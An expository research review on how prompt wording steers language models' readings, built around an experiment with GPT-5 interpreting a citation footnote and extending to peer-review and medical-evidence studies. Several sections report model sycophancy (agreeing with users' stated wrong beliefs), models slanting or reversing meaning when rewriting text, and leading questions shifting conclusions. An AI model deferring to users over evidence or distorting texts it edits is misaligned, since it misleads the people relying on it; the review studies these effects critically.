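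These flaws have little effect on the results for "enrol", "genealog" and "slippag", which are unusual stems with few accidental matches. They matter more for the generic terms, where Simons found his largest effects. The share of readings containing "reference" was 35.6 points lower under the 4-step scaffold than under the 1-step prompt. The share was also lower for "citation", by 32.4 points, and "source", by 8.9 points, but it was 3.6 points higher for "genealog".

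Simons takes this as a sign that a scaffold can temper generic echo. But the 4-step readings are over a third shorter, which leaves less room for any given word. If a word occurs at a constant rate per character, shortening the readings that much can lower the share containing it by at most 16 points. Length therefore explains some of the drop in "reference", though probably less than half. The rest may come from the quoting that GPT-5 had already done in the intermediate steps. The nudges probably have little to do with the drop, because the words "citation" and "reference" appear throughout both base prompts and the footnote, which is about the difference between the two terms.

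### Examples as a description of the task

One possible reason GPT-5 picks up a nudge's ideas or words is that the examples clarify an unclear request. In his base prompts, Simons asks what "additional meanings or functions" a citation may serve, which could be almost anything. Five examples of hidden rhetorical moves indicate what sort of answer he wants.

People usually give a model examples to show it what is being asked, and examples can evidently do this even when their answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, summarises an older finding by Min and colleagues on examples that pair a question with an answer. The format of the examples and the range of possible answers mattered more than whether the answers were correct, and even random answers helped.

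Context can also settle what a question means. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave a model the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top continuations included "love" and "football". When they put a sentence about Russia's primary language before it, the top continuations became words related to Spanish. The added sentence makes clear that the question is about literal languages, though it contains no information about Argentina.

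*CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test of whether models can analyse spectral data from physics, reports that in early trials models sometimes repeated the answers from the prompt's examples without reasoning about the question. The developers then made sure that no example had the same answer as the question being tested. Simons could not have done this with Toward, because he wanted its examples to fit the footnote. When the model says in a Toward reading that a citation mutes a critic, it may have concluded this from the texts or repeated an example.

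Models do not always copy an example in the prompt, however. In an experiment in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025), models had to write a sentence containing certain words in a set order. The prompt included one example whose template would work for any list of words: "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." The models' sentences became more alike, but they often did not use the template and were more natural than it.

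### Priming by the prompt's words

In psychology, *priming* means that something a person has just encountered influences their next response. Language models show a comparable effect, even when the earlier material is irrelevant. Niu and colleagues put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before questions like what colour mangoes are on the inside. The random word became a more probable answer in all five models they tested, an effect they call *contextual entrainment*. Such words normally have a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context can multiply that by 10 to 100. Contextual entrainment offers a simple explanation for why the rare word "slippage" became more common while the idea it expresses did not.

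Larger models seem to be influenced less by a text's exact words and more by its subject or style. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, showed models an opinion on one survey question and then asked them a different one. In the smallest Qwen3 model, each word or word piece of the opinion became on average about 50 times more probable as part of the answer, and in the largest about 28 times. The probability of another opinion, which answered the new question but wasn't in the prompt, rose by about 6% per word in the smallest model and 31% in the largest. (These figures are converted from the logarithms in the paper.) The models tested are far smaller than GPT-5, but if the trend continues, a frontier model should repeat a nudge less and absorb more of its themes.

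Copying words and copying meaning also appear to be separate processes inside a model. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. They found that some heads copy text piece by piece and others copy the meaning of whole words. When they disabled 32 of the piece-by-piece heads in Llama-2-7b and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. When they disabled the meaning heads, the model got worse at translation and synonyms but could still copy nonsense. These results concern the meanings of single words and names, which are far simpler than an interpretation of a footnote. Still, they help explain how a prompt could steer a model's interpretation without its words reappearing in the output.

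*Semantic leakage* occurs when the meaning of something in the prompt influences an answer it has no bearing on. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) introduced the term and reported that leakage is stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The title refers to an example in which a model is told that a man likes yellow and gives his job as school bus driver. This could be a bad guess about the man rather than priming, since people's tastes and jobs might be related.

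Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that possibility by giving the taste to somebody else. For example, a prompt says that Henry likes koalas and then asks for Michael's favourite food. All nine models still gave answers closer in meaning to koalas than when the prompt left Henry out, and for four of them the effect was larger than when the taste belonged to the person in the question. In a second experiment, models guessed the gender of someone who had only walked past a place or activity associated with women, such as a cosmetics store. They answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for someone walking down the street. Across male and female stereotypes, walking past had 73% of the effect of shopping there or taking part.

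In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found that ideas related to a secret word can leak into a model's stories even when the word itself doesn't appear. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but a model asked which of two stories went with a given word was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A count of the prompt's words, like Simons's, would not have detected the influence of "lighthouse" on that story.

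Two of their other results, though, suggest a weaker effect on scholarly interpretation. When they asked for five-paragraph essays, most models leaked at around chance level, and Simons's readings are presumably more like essays than stories because they are short, argumentative and tied to evidence. GPT-5.4, the relative of GPT-5 in the study, also behaved differently from most of the other models. When the prompt gave it a word without asking for secrecy, the correct story was identifiable 99% of the time. When the prompt asked for secrecy, this fell to 42%, slightly below chance. A model told that its word is "violin" may well interpret that as a request to write about violins, so much of the 99% could come from following an apparent request rather than from priming.

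### Deference to the user

The remaining possibility is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with views the user states or implies. A user who writes that a neutral reference can hide a correction probably believes it, and perhaps hopes to find such a correction.

Models can be sycophantic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, told seven small models that the user believed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and on average the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time. They agreed more often when the prompt said "I believe" than when it said "They believe", as one would expect if deference to the user plays a part. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made almost no difference.

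On newer models, how reliable the claim looks seems to matter more. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. They were also about as likely to adopt the user's mistake when only an independent grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the idea that they are trying to please. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in light of new information.

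Simons's nudges are general remarks in the part of the prompt that defines the model's role. They state no personal opinion and read more like a textbook than like a user hoping for agreement. The tone of the prompt may also matter. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement of 93% with a casual prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with an expert framing. Simons's prompt is formal and casts GPT-5 as a specialist.

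So deference to the user looks like the weakest of these explanations for his results. But these studies used questions with correct answers, which provide some check against agreeing with the user. There is no comparable check when the question is whether a footnote contains a veiled correction, so a model might agree much more with a user who begins with "I suspect."

### Tests that would separate the explanations

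Simons's experiment wasn't designed to choose between these explanations, and more than one could be true. They do make different predictions about variations on the Toward nudge:

| Variation | If examples describe the task | If words prime related words | If the model defers to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same examples in synonyms | Themes shift as before | Themes shift about as before, since the meanings are close | Themes shift as before |
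| The same words in a paragraph with no slant | No shift | Themes still shift | No shift |
| Readings that the nudge implies but doesn't state | More frequent | More frequent only if close in meaning to the nudge's words | More frequent if the user seems to favour them |
| The same examples, which the user calls unconvincing | Smaller shift | Themes still shift | Themes shift the other way |

The synonym test is mainly useful for measuring copying. The prompt could say "redraw an idea's family tree" instead of "rewrite an idea's genealogy". If GPT-5 takes its vocabulary from the prompt, "genealogy" should fall back to its usual frequency and "family tree" should become common. If the themes still shift as before, the model's ideas don't depend on that vocabulary. These results wouldn't rule out priming, because semantic leakage works through meaning, and "family tree" means much the same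 as "genealogy".

A test for priming would keep the slanted prompt's words but remove the slant. For example, the prompt could include a note from an unrelated archive about the genealogy of two rival theatre companies and the audiences they enrolled. If readings about rival camps then became more common, the words alone would be enough to cause the increase.

Such a paragraph is hard to write. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affect a model's test performance and found that whether an influential adjective raises or lowers performance depends on its grammatical role and position. The words should therefore keep roughly the same roles and the same place in the prompt. Irrelevant words can also affect a model's answers, and *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) describes adding random concepts to a prompt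 to make answers more varied. The comparison should therefore be with another irrelevant paragraph of the same length, with equally unusual words. Chen and colleagues did something like this on a small scale when they compared "a cosmetics store" with "some store".

The researcher would have to list the implied readings before running anything. For example, Toward never mentions authors who cite their predecessors to present their own work as the obvious next step, but this is the same kind of move as its examples. If that reading became more common, GPT-5 would have generalised from the examples, which copying can't explain. Simons's data contain an accidental version of this test, but the result is ambiguous. Away made readings about the journal more common without mentioning journals. This seems to support the idea that examples describe the task, but priming could also explain it, because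 Away mentions "social ties" and the journal is called *Social Studies of Science*. A better test would use readings that share no words with the nudge.

The easiest way to test deference is to change the user's stated opinion of the examples. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions. They presented every belief in two opposite versions, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it half the time. For footnote 6, the user could endorse the five examples in one prompt, and in another attribute them to a colleague and call them far-fetched.

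The second prompt should not tell GPT-5 to avoid the examples, because that would introduce a new effect. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, most of them steered conspicuously away from it. A model whose secret word was "patience" wrote about a man hurling a plate at the wall and driving off at over ninety. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that forbidding a concept removed nearly all explicit mentions of it, but the outputs still stayed closer to the concept than when the prompt never mentioned it.

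## What the nudges did not change

Most of the ideas in GPT-5's readings of footnote 6 appeared about equally often with the Toward paragraph, with the Away paragraph and with neither. The second most common theme, that Chubin and Moitra are heading off criticism, appeared in 37 of 150 readings with Toward, 35 with Away and 34 with no nudge. Simons names three other themes that changed little in frequency: that Chubin and Moitra show they know the distinction, that they claim the right to reshape it, and that they postpone it so that their results become the payoff.

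The two leading themes also kept their order in all three conditions, with licensing loose use of the terms first and heading off criticism second. Of the 21 themes, 19 occurred without any nudge, and the other two (teaching and downplaying Price) were rare even with one.

Readings with the same label can still differ, though. Simons uses the label of heading off criticism for both a reading about muddled terms, from a run without a nudge, and a reading about Price's critics, from a run with Toward. With finer labels, he might have found that the nudges changed which criticism GPT-5 described.

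GPT-5's answers were even more uniform in the first stage. It called the citation supplementary every time and gave Price and Gilbert and Woolgar the same label in 29 of the 30 runs. But no run at this stage included a nudge, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5 resists nudges. Simons had also told the model to rely on the explicit wording and not to speculate about hidden motives, which largely rules out the label "negational" for such a polite footnote.

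Language models are not always this consistent. In *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann asked four older models to divide texts into units of meaning, ten times each. Qwen2.5 divided Schiller's "Ode to Joy" into anywhere from 7 to 83 sections. ChatGPT-4 was much more consistent on the poem, with 24 to 27 sections, but it divided a Bible passage into 21 or 22 sections in German and 7 to 10 in English.

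### Measuring the whole shift

Simons tests each theme separately and doesn't report how much the overall mix of themes changed. The calculation below uses only his published counts, but it is not his own.

The 150 readings with Toward received 305 theme labels, and the 150 with no nudge received 277. The first step is to turn each theme's count into a share of its total. Loose use of the terms makes up 69 of the 305 labels with Toward (22.6%) and 76 of the 277 without (27.4%), a gap of 4.8 points. For downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar, the gap is 3.6 points in the other direction. The next step is to add up the gaps for all 21 themes, ignoring their direction, and halve the total, because moving a label from a theme with too many to a theme with too few closes two gaps at once:

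share of labels to reassign = ½ × Σ |Toward share − no-nudge share|

The gaps between the two distributions add up to 27.7 points, so about 42 of the 305 Toward labels (13.9%) would have to move to a different theme for the distributions to match.

That sounds like a lot, but two batches from the same prompt wouldn't match either. Suppose the nudge does nothing, and every label in both batches is an independent draw from one pool, where each theme has its combined share *p* of the 582 labels. The average gap for a theme is then about

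0.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/305 + 1/277))

For the theme "loose use of the terms", *p* is 24.9%, and chance alone produces an average gap of 2.9 points. Adding up these chance gaps for all the themes and halving the total gives 12.5%. Chance would typically move the result about 2.4 points either way from one pair of batches to the next, so the observed 13.9% is within the range typical of chance.

The same calculation works for the other comparisons:

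| Comparison | Labels to reassign | Average from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Toward and no nudge | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Away and no nudge | 15.9% | 13.2% |
| Toward and Away | 17.0% | 12.9% |
| 4-step and 1-step | 13.0% | 10.6% |

Only the difference between Toward and Away stands out, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Nearly half of the difference comes from four themes: consensus, the journal, teaching, and downplaying Gilbert and Woolgar.

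The 12.5% chance level assumes independent draws, but the draws aren't independent. A reading can't receive the same label twice, and the prompt requires the five readings in a run to differ. Both restrictions probably make the counts vary less than independent draws would, in which case the true chance level is below 12.5% and a little more of the shift is real. But some labels tend to occur together, which makes the total vary more. With the run-by-run data, one could settle this by shuffling whole runs between the conditions and recalculating the figure each time.

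These totals show no wholesale change in how GPT-5 read the footnote, whatever the exact baseline. The evidence for steering comes from particular themes, and adding up 21 noisy gaps can easily hide a real change in three or four of them.

### The rebuke GPT-5 never wrote

Simons did not find Gilbert's interpretation, that the footnote is a veiled rebuke over missing credit, in full in any of the 450 readings.

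In the 45 runs with the scaffold, GPT-5 never read "introduced ... then reiterated" as a reprimand, though its intermediate notes show that it noticed the clues. In all 45, it flagged the wording as something that might carry a judgement, and in 41 it noticed that the 1974 article doesn't credit Price for the distinction. But in 40 runs it took the wording to be about hierarchy, ancestry and playing down Gilbert and Woolgar's critical stance.

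The missing credit then mostly dropped out before the final readings, and only three of the 450 mention it explicitly. The one closest to Gilbert says that Chubin and Moitra return the credit to Price, but concludes that they are siding with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, over sociology. Another suggests nearly the opposite, that "reiterated" obscures a real difference between the two sources. The third mentions the omission in passing, and Simons suspects that GPT-5 included it only because the prompt required each reading to use something from the earlier steps.

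Toward did make GPT-5 rely more on the crucial word, "reiterated". With the scaffold and Toward together, 35% of readings mention it, 11 percentage points more than with the scaffold alone. The additional mentions appear in readings about lineage and positioning.

The rebuke appeared in none of the 450 runs, but that does not rule it out. Only 30 of those runs included Toward, and if each had a 10% chance of producing the rebuke, there would still be about a 1 in 24 chance that none of them did.

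### Why it might be missing

Simons thinks training may be part of the explanation. OpenAI trains its models on people's preferences, which tend to reward cooperative and conciliatory answers, so GPT-5 may have a mild bias against interpretations that set scholars against each other. This would be similar to sycophancy, except that the model would be agreeable about everyone, not just towards the user.

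However, GPT-5 was hardly charitable to Chubin and Moitra. In 73 readings they play down Gilbert and Woolgar's discussion, and in 33 they use the pair's authority for their own ends. Another 33 labels describe readings in which they challenge somebody's treatment of the distinction. In one of these, they gently object to Gilbert and Woolgar's demand that everyone distinguish the two terms. If training did create a bias, it must be narrow, permitting readings that involve calculation or intellectual disagreement but not a complaint about manners.

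Toward has the fewest of these challenge labels, with 5, compared with 11 for no nudge and 17 for Away. Away mentions lavish praise as a disguise for criticism, which may have raised its count. Nobody chose this grouping in advance, so the differences are only suggestive, but they are not what one would expect if Toward's "corrective undertone" had led GPT-5 to look for criticism.

Another possibility is that GPT-5 needed explicit permission to look for veiled reprimands or disputes over credit. Simons suggests that a prompt inviting such readings might produce some. He also reports giving ChatGPT both papers and asking whether Gilbert and Woolgar should have cited Price. It answered that on balance they should have, since Price had presented the distinction as his own proposal and they reused even his notation. It called Gilbert's suggestion "not crazy as a matter of credit". So the model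 will criticize a missing citation when asked. But Simons had already brought up the admonishment in the same conversation, so the answer is poor evidence of what ChatGPT would suggest unaided.

Toward comes very close to giving permission, which weakens the permission explanation. Its first example is a neutral reference with a corrective undertone "hinting at overlooked connections or antecedents". If the neutral reference is the one to Gilbert and Woolgar and the overlooked antecedent is Price, the example contains most of Gilbert's argument. Perhaps the paragraph's other four examples outweighed it.

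Or perhaps Gilbert's reading is unusual, and he arrived at it because he had co-written the article in question. Simons notes that the linguist John Swales used the footnote in 1986 to show how elusive negative references are. Nobody has asked thirty sociologists for five readings each, so we don't know how often people would read the footnote as a rebuke. If they typically did so only once in a thousand readings, the absence of that reading here would need no explanation.

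This is probably the best of the three explanations, but I don't expect it to be complete. The prompt calls for readings that contradict or complicate the label "supplementary", and "negational" is the most direct contradiction in Chubin and Moitra's scheme.

### The slant in every prompt

The text shared by all six prompts, including those with no nudge, may partly explain this. It includes instructions to treat citations as "deliberate and strategic acts" and to study them as rhetorical devices as well as acknowledgements. It also includes a question about how the authors "position themselves" towards the people they cite. A model that follows these instructions will naturally write about strategy and positioning. A complaint about missing credit fits better with Kaplan's view of a citation as the payment of a debt, which the prompts mention only in passing.

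The shared instructions also produced the largest change in the experiment. GPT-5 found a routine reference in every first-stage run, but then wrote 450 readings in which it looked for something more. It had the full articles by then, but Simons had also told it to complicate the first result, which is an explicit instruction, not a nudge. Nobody knows whether Toward would make GPT-5's readings more suspicious if the rest of the prompt didn't already require suspicion.

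Asking for five different readings further limits how much a nudge can change the counts. If GPT-5 always listed bridging rival camps second and a nudge moved it to first, the count would stay at one reading in every run. A scholar who asked for only one reading would see bridging go from never appearing to appearing every time. Most people who ask a model about a footnote probably want one answer, so Simons's percentages could understate how much a nudge would affect what they get.

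The obvious test is to remove the sentence about strategic acts and run everything again. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, with the prompt behind "Explain this post", a feature of the social network X that uses the AI model Grok. They had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, five times each. Its explanations were 24 percentage points more likely to support the post's position when the post opposed abortion rights than when it supported them.

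X's prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed them one at a time, and only one removal clearly changed this imbalance. The guideline they removed in that case tells Grok to challenge mainstream narratives and doesn't mention abortion. Without it, most of the imbalance disappeared, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero. A general instruction about attitude can evidently slant answers on a specific subject, and "citations are strategic" is also an instruction of that kind.

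### Reframing without a nudge

Even a prompt with no slant would not give a neutral baseline, because models have framing habits of their own. In their main experiment, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics. The prompt told the models to preserve the meaning and voice of the original. The researchers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by its similarity to posts that people had labelled. They looked mainly at whether rewrites that stayed on the same side as the original had become more or less favourable.

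The scores shifted consistently and in similar directions across models from different companies. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable on every topic in one collection except atheism. That collection includes posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift may be general enthusiasm rather than political opinion. A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted its edits (the correlation was 0.41), so asking a model what it thinks of a text is not a reliable way to predict how it will slant a rewrite. On atheism, the models expressed a positive view when asked directly but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

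Smaller edits can also change a text's meaning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with revisions by three models. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, told to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is nearly the reverse. The prompt also contained suggestions, in the form of an expert's feedback on the essay, but the models generally changed the essays' emotional tone even more without the feedback.

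Summaries give more room for framing because they have to leave things out. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) studied one-sentence summaries that 27 systems, most of them now old, wrote of BBC articles. For one article, the human summary listed the meats that, according to a study, South African shops had sold as burgers and sausages, while a model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". In health and science, 31% of the human summaries imposed an interpretation of this kind, and many of the larger models did so more often. Three GPT models did most of the labelling, though, and their agreement with a human expert was good but far from perfect.

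If the rebuke was missing because training made models conciliatory in general, they should also soften what they summarise. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that GPT-3.5 turned negative news interviews into neutral summaries in 11.2% of cases, but also turned neutral interviews into negative summaries in 8.6%. The models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested added negative words as well as positive ones. Neither result suggests a strong general aversion to conflict, although neither study tested GPT-5.

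In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined more than 880,000 texts and found that models kept the core content when they polished people's writing. The style became less varied, with differences in the complexity of the writing falling by 21–50%. Because these results are averages, some texts could still have been seriously distorted, but they suggest that a reversal like Claude Haiku's is the exception.

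Models' habits can also show up when they judge scholarly work. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, each with one review that a detection tool attributed to a human and one that it attributed to a model. The models' scores were one point higher on average, and their reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance. The reviewers' prompts are unknown, so the higher scores could reflect the models' own leanings or requests for a favourable review.

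## Opposite prompts about the same papers: effects on judgements and conclusions

One has to give a model the same paper several times, changing only the prompt, to find out whether a generous review reflects the model's own leanings or the reviewer's request. Peer review suits this test well because reviews usually include a numerical score and some conferences publish all their submissions, including rejected ones.

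### Three reviews of each paper

In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) used three prompts to request reviews of about 27,000 papers submitted between 2018 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They used ChatPDF, a service for asking questions about PDF files, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. In the neutral prompt, they asked for a summary, a rating from 1 to 10 (where 6 or more favours acceptance), and a review covering soundness, novelty, clarity and significance. In the other two, they asked for the same things but specified a "POSITIVE" or a "NEGATIVE" review.

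Demetrio and colleagues describe this as a change of a single word, but the prompts in their appendix differ by more than that. The positive prompt also sets a minimum rating of 6, and the negative one sets a maximum of 5. These are explicit instructions, not nudges, so the verdicts themselves reveal little. It is more informative to look at which ratings the model chose within the permitted range, and what it did when the prompt requested neither outcome:

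| Prompt | Permitted ratings | Ratings the model gave |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 to 10 | Nearly always 6 or more, most often 8; a 5 in only 35 reviews |
| Positive | 6 to 10 | Nearly always 8 or 9 |
| Negative | 1 to 5 | Mostly 4, "Ok but not good enough" |

The model was favourable by default, so the positive prompt changed its reviews little, while the negative prompt changed them greatly. Comparing the neutral reviews with only the positive or only the negative ones would therefore understate or overstate the effect of slant, respectively. With the neutral prompt, the model recommended accepting almost every paper, so its ratings were useless for predicting rejections.

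The model's ratings remained somewhat favourable even when it was told to be negative. If it had only been avoiding extremes, it would have given ratings of about 8 under the positive prompt and about 3 under the negative one, but under the negative prompt it mostly gave a 4.

Demetrio and colleagues also counted words. The table shows how often some of them appear in an average review:

| Word | Neutral | Positive | Negative |
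|---|---|---|---|
| "soundness" (in every prompt) | 2.08 | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| "novelty" (in every prompt) | 3.37 | 2.86 | 5.10 |
| "significance" (in every prompt) | 3.91 | 3.53 | 5.87 |
| "strength" (in every prompt) | 3.67 | 2.97 | 2.86 |
| "weakness" (in every prompt) | 2.65 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
| "innovative" (in no prompt) | 1.28 | 2.13 | 0.50 |
| "commendable" (in no prompt) | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

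The prompts' keywords reappear in at least 98% of the reviews. This isn't good evidence of copying, because the prompts require the model to address the criteria those keywords name. It also can't show lexical echo, since all three prompts contain the words.

The slant did change how often the model used certain words. "Novelty" appears about 50% more often in negative reviews than in neutral ones, although the prompts mention it equally often and the reviews are of similar length. Perhaps the model returns to each criterion to explain how the paper fails it. "Weakness", however, is rarer in negative reviews than in neutral ones, which may be because a one-sided review has less need to sort its points under headings.

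"Innovative" is better evidence that the prompts steer the reviews without the model just copying their words, since none of the prompts contains it. It appears in 91% of the positive reviews, 70% of the neutral ones and even 48% of the negative ones, which were supposed to argue for rejection. However, the count would include both "an innovative method" and "not innovative enough".

### Scores, rankings and reasons

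A harsh prompt could lower every paper's score by the same amount, or it could change the papers' ranking. Only a change in ranking would matter to an editor who accepts the top quarter of submissions.

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, looked at both, using ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same 7,083 ICLR submissions. Adding guidance for area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee decisions, made the model much stricter. The guidance stresses selectivity and includes an instruction to choose the lower rating when undecided. The model's average excess over the human ratings fell from 1.46 points to 0.20, but its rank correlation with them only went from 0.377 to 0.387. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

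The guidance corrected the model's overly generous ratings but didn't make it noticeably better at telling good papers from bad. The order of the papers may still have changed, because two different rankings can agree equally well with a third.

The harshest prompt supplied past score patterns and told the model to lower its preliminary rating, usually by about one point. The average excess shrank to 0.05, which would make this prompt the best by that measure alone, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321.

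Some further evidence suggests that comparisons hold up better than scores when the prompt changes. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether a paper's writing style affects the score a model gives it. In preliminary trials, using other review prompts did not change the direction or significance of any effect. Reviewers can also try to cancel the model's favourable default by slanting the prompt the other way. Markhasin (2025) did this in *AI-Driven Scholarly Peer Review via Persistent Workflow Prompting, Meta-Prompting, and Meta-Reasoning* by giving the model a deliberately negative persona, but he demonstrated it on only one paper, which isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect.

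A gentler slant is to suggest a score. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, did this for 98 publications in the allied health professions, which specialists had already rated from 1 to 4. They suggested each of the four scores in turn, and the model's final score matched the suggestion 31.89% of the time. They conclude that the models don't simply copy the number. The suggestions seem to have had little effect, because a model that gave a paper the same score whatever the suggestion would still match 25% of the time.

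Suggesting the specialists' own score worked better. With this suggestion, Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model, agreed with the specialists on 84% of the papers, up from 64% without a suggestion. The gains in the other settings ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points. Most of the papers were rated around 3, so these suggestions were probably more believable than a suggestion that a good paper deserves a 1.

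The reasons in the reviews changed less than the scores. Preiss and Yang listed the points that the specialists had held against each paper and checked how many appeared in the model's review. Among papers that the model had originally scored too high, its reviews covered 24% of those points when the suggestion brought the score down to the specialists' score, and 20% when the score stayed too high (counting partial matches as half). Reviews with corrected scores did use less language about novelty and world-leading work, so their tone improved, but they still left out most of the specialists' criticisms.

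Another model did the labelling, and the publications came from one field at one university. Still, the result suggests that prompting a model to be "more critical" may lower a paper's score without the model finding the paper's actual problems.

### The same clinical trials under opposite questions

People often ask leading questions without meaning to. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether such questions change what a model concludes from medical evidence. For each of 368 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises clinical trials, they collected the abstracts of the trials reviewed, about five per review on average. They wrote 6,614 pairs of questions, such as "How effective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?" and "How ineffective is meditation therapy for anxiety disorders?"

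Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the same abstracts with both questions. They had to answer in about 150 words and cite an abstract for each fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the treatment effect described in each answer as an increase in the outcome, a decrease, no change or uncertain. Two answers counted as agreeing if they had the same label.

For a baseline, Yun and colleagues asked each positive question twice. The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Answers to opposite questions agreed 72.0% of the time. (These figures cover the 5,888 pairs in technical language. For the 726 pairs in plain language, the rates were 75.5% and 71.9%.)

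They express the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of agreement are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing:

odds for the repeated question = 76.2 ÷ 23.8 = 3.20

odds for opposite questions = 72.0 ÷ 28.0 = 2.57

odds ratio = 2.57 ÷ 3.20 = 0.80

Their regression gives the same result as a coefficient of −0.219, since e^(−0.219) is also 0.80.

Agreement fell by 4.2 percentage points, which is about 6% of its original level, not 20%. Of every 100 pairs of opposite questions, 28 led to different conclusions. Asking the positive question twice would have led to different conclusions in about 24 of every 100 pairs, so most of the inconsistency is run-to-run variation.

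The effect is probably real, because agreement fell in all eight models. But the regression's reported standard error of 0.015 understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if about 94,000 comparisons were independent, when they all concern the same 368 reviews.

A harder problem is that Yun and colleagues never asked the negative questions twice. "How ineffective is meditation therapy?" is a strange question and may produce more erratic answers than the positive version. Agreement would then fall even if the negative wording didn't make the answers more negative. The published results give only agreement rates, so they don't show which way the conclusions moved.

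Labelling errors could also have affected the measured effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers, and nobody systematically checked its labels by hand. It got about two thirds of the items right on a related, harder test. Random errors would make the effect look smaller than it is, but any errors caused by the double negatives in some answers would make it look larger.

### When the references stay the same

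Asking opposite questions barely changed which abstracts the models cited. Yun and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of abstracts cited in both answers by the number cited in either. If one answer cites trials 1, 2 and 3 and the other cites 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. Average overlap was 0 to 0.04 lower for opposite questions than for repeated ones, depending on the model. For GPT-5.1 the difference rounded to 0.00, even though its conclusions agreed less often when the questions were opposite.

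Readers who check a model's answer by looking at its sources can miss the effect of a slanted question. The slant can change what the model concludes from the references even when the list stays the same and every reference is real and relevant.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, however. On the same scale from 0 to 1, agreement about the conclusion fell by only 0.042. Citation overlap, averaged over the eight models, fell by 0.015, about a third as much. There were also only about five abstracts to choose from, which left little room for different citations. A better test would measure the overlap only in pairs with different conclusions, but Yun and colleagues don't report this.

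### Several turns in the same direction

Yun and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user stays positive or negative about a treatment throughout. In the positive version, the user first asks how effective the treatment is, then mentions a friend's success and positive testimonials online. The user next says, "This means I should get X, that's safe right?", where X is the treatment. Finally, the user thanks the model for its advice and says they will go ahead as it recommended, whether or not it recommended anything. The negative version has the same structure.

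| Type of exchange | Positive version twice | Opposite versions | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Conversation of four turns | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 | 0.67 |

The gap was more than twice as large in conversations, and it grew from turn to turn for most models. GPT-5.1 was one of two exceptions.

The gap grew by 4.7 points between the two rows. Of that, 3.0 points came from the baseline, because positive conversations agreed more with each other, and 1.7 came from opposite conversations agreeing less. This is consistent with repeated encouragement fixing a model on one answer. A scholar who runs such a conversation twice and gets the same conclusion might take the agreement as a sign of reliability, when it is partly an effect of the slant.

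The friend and the testimonials are also a kind of evidence, though a poor one. The information in the prompt therefore varied across these conversations, even though the abstracts were the same.

### Questions that presuppose the answer

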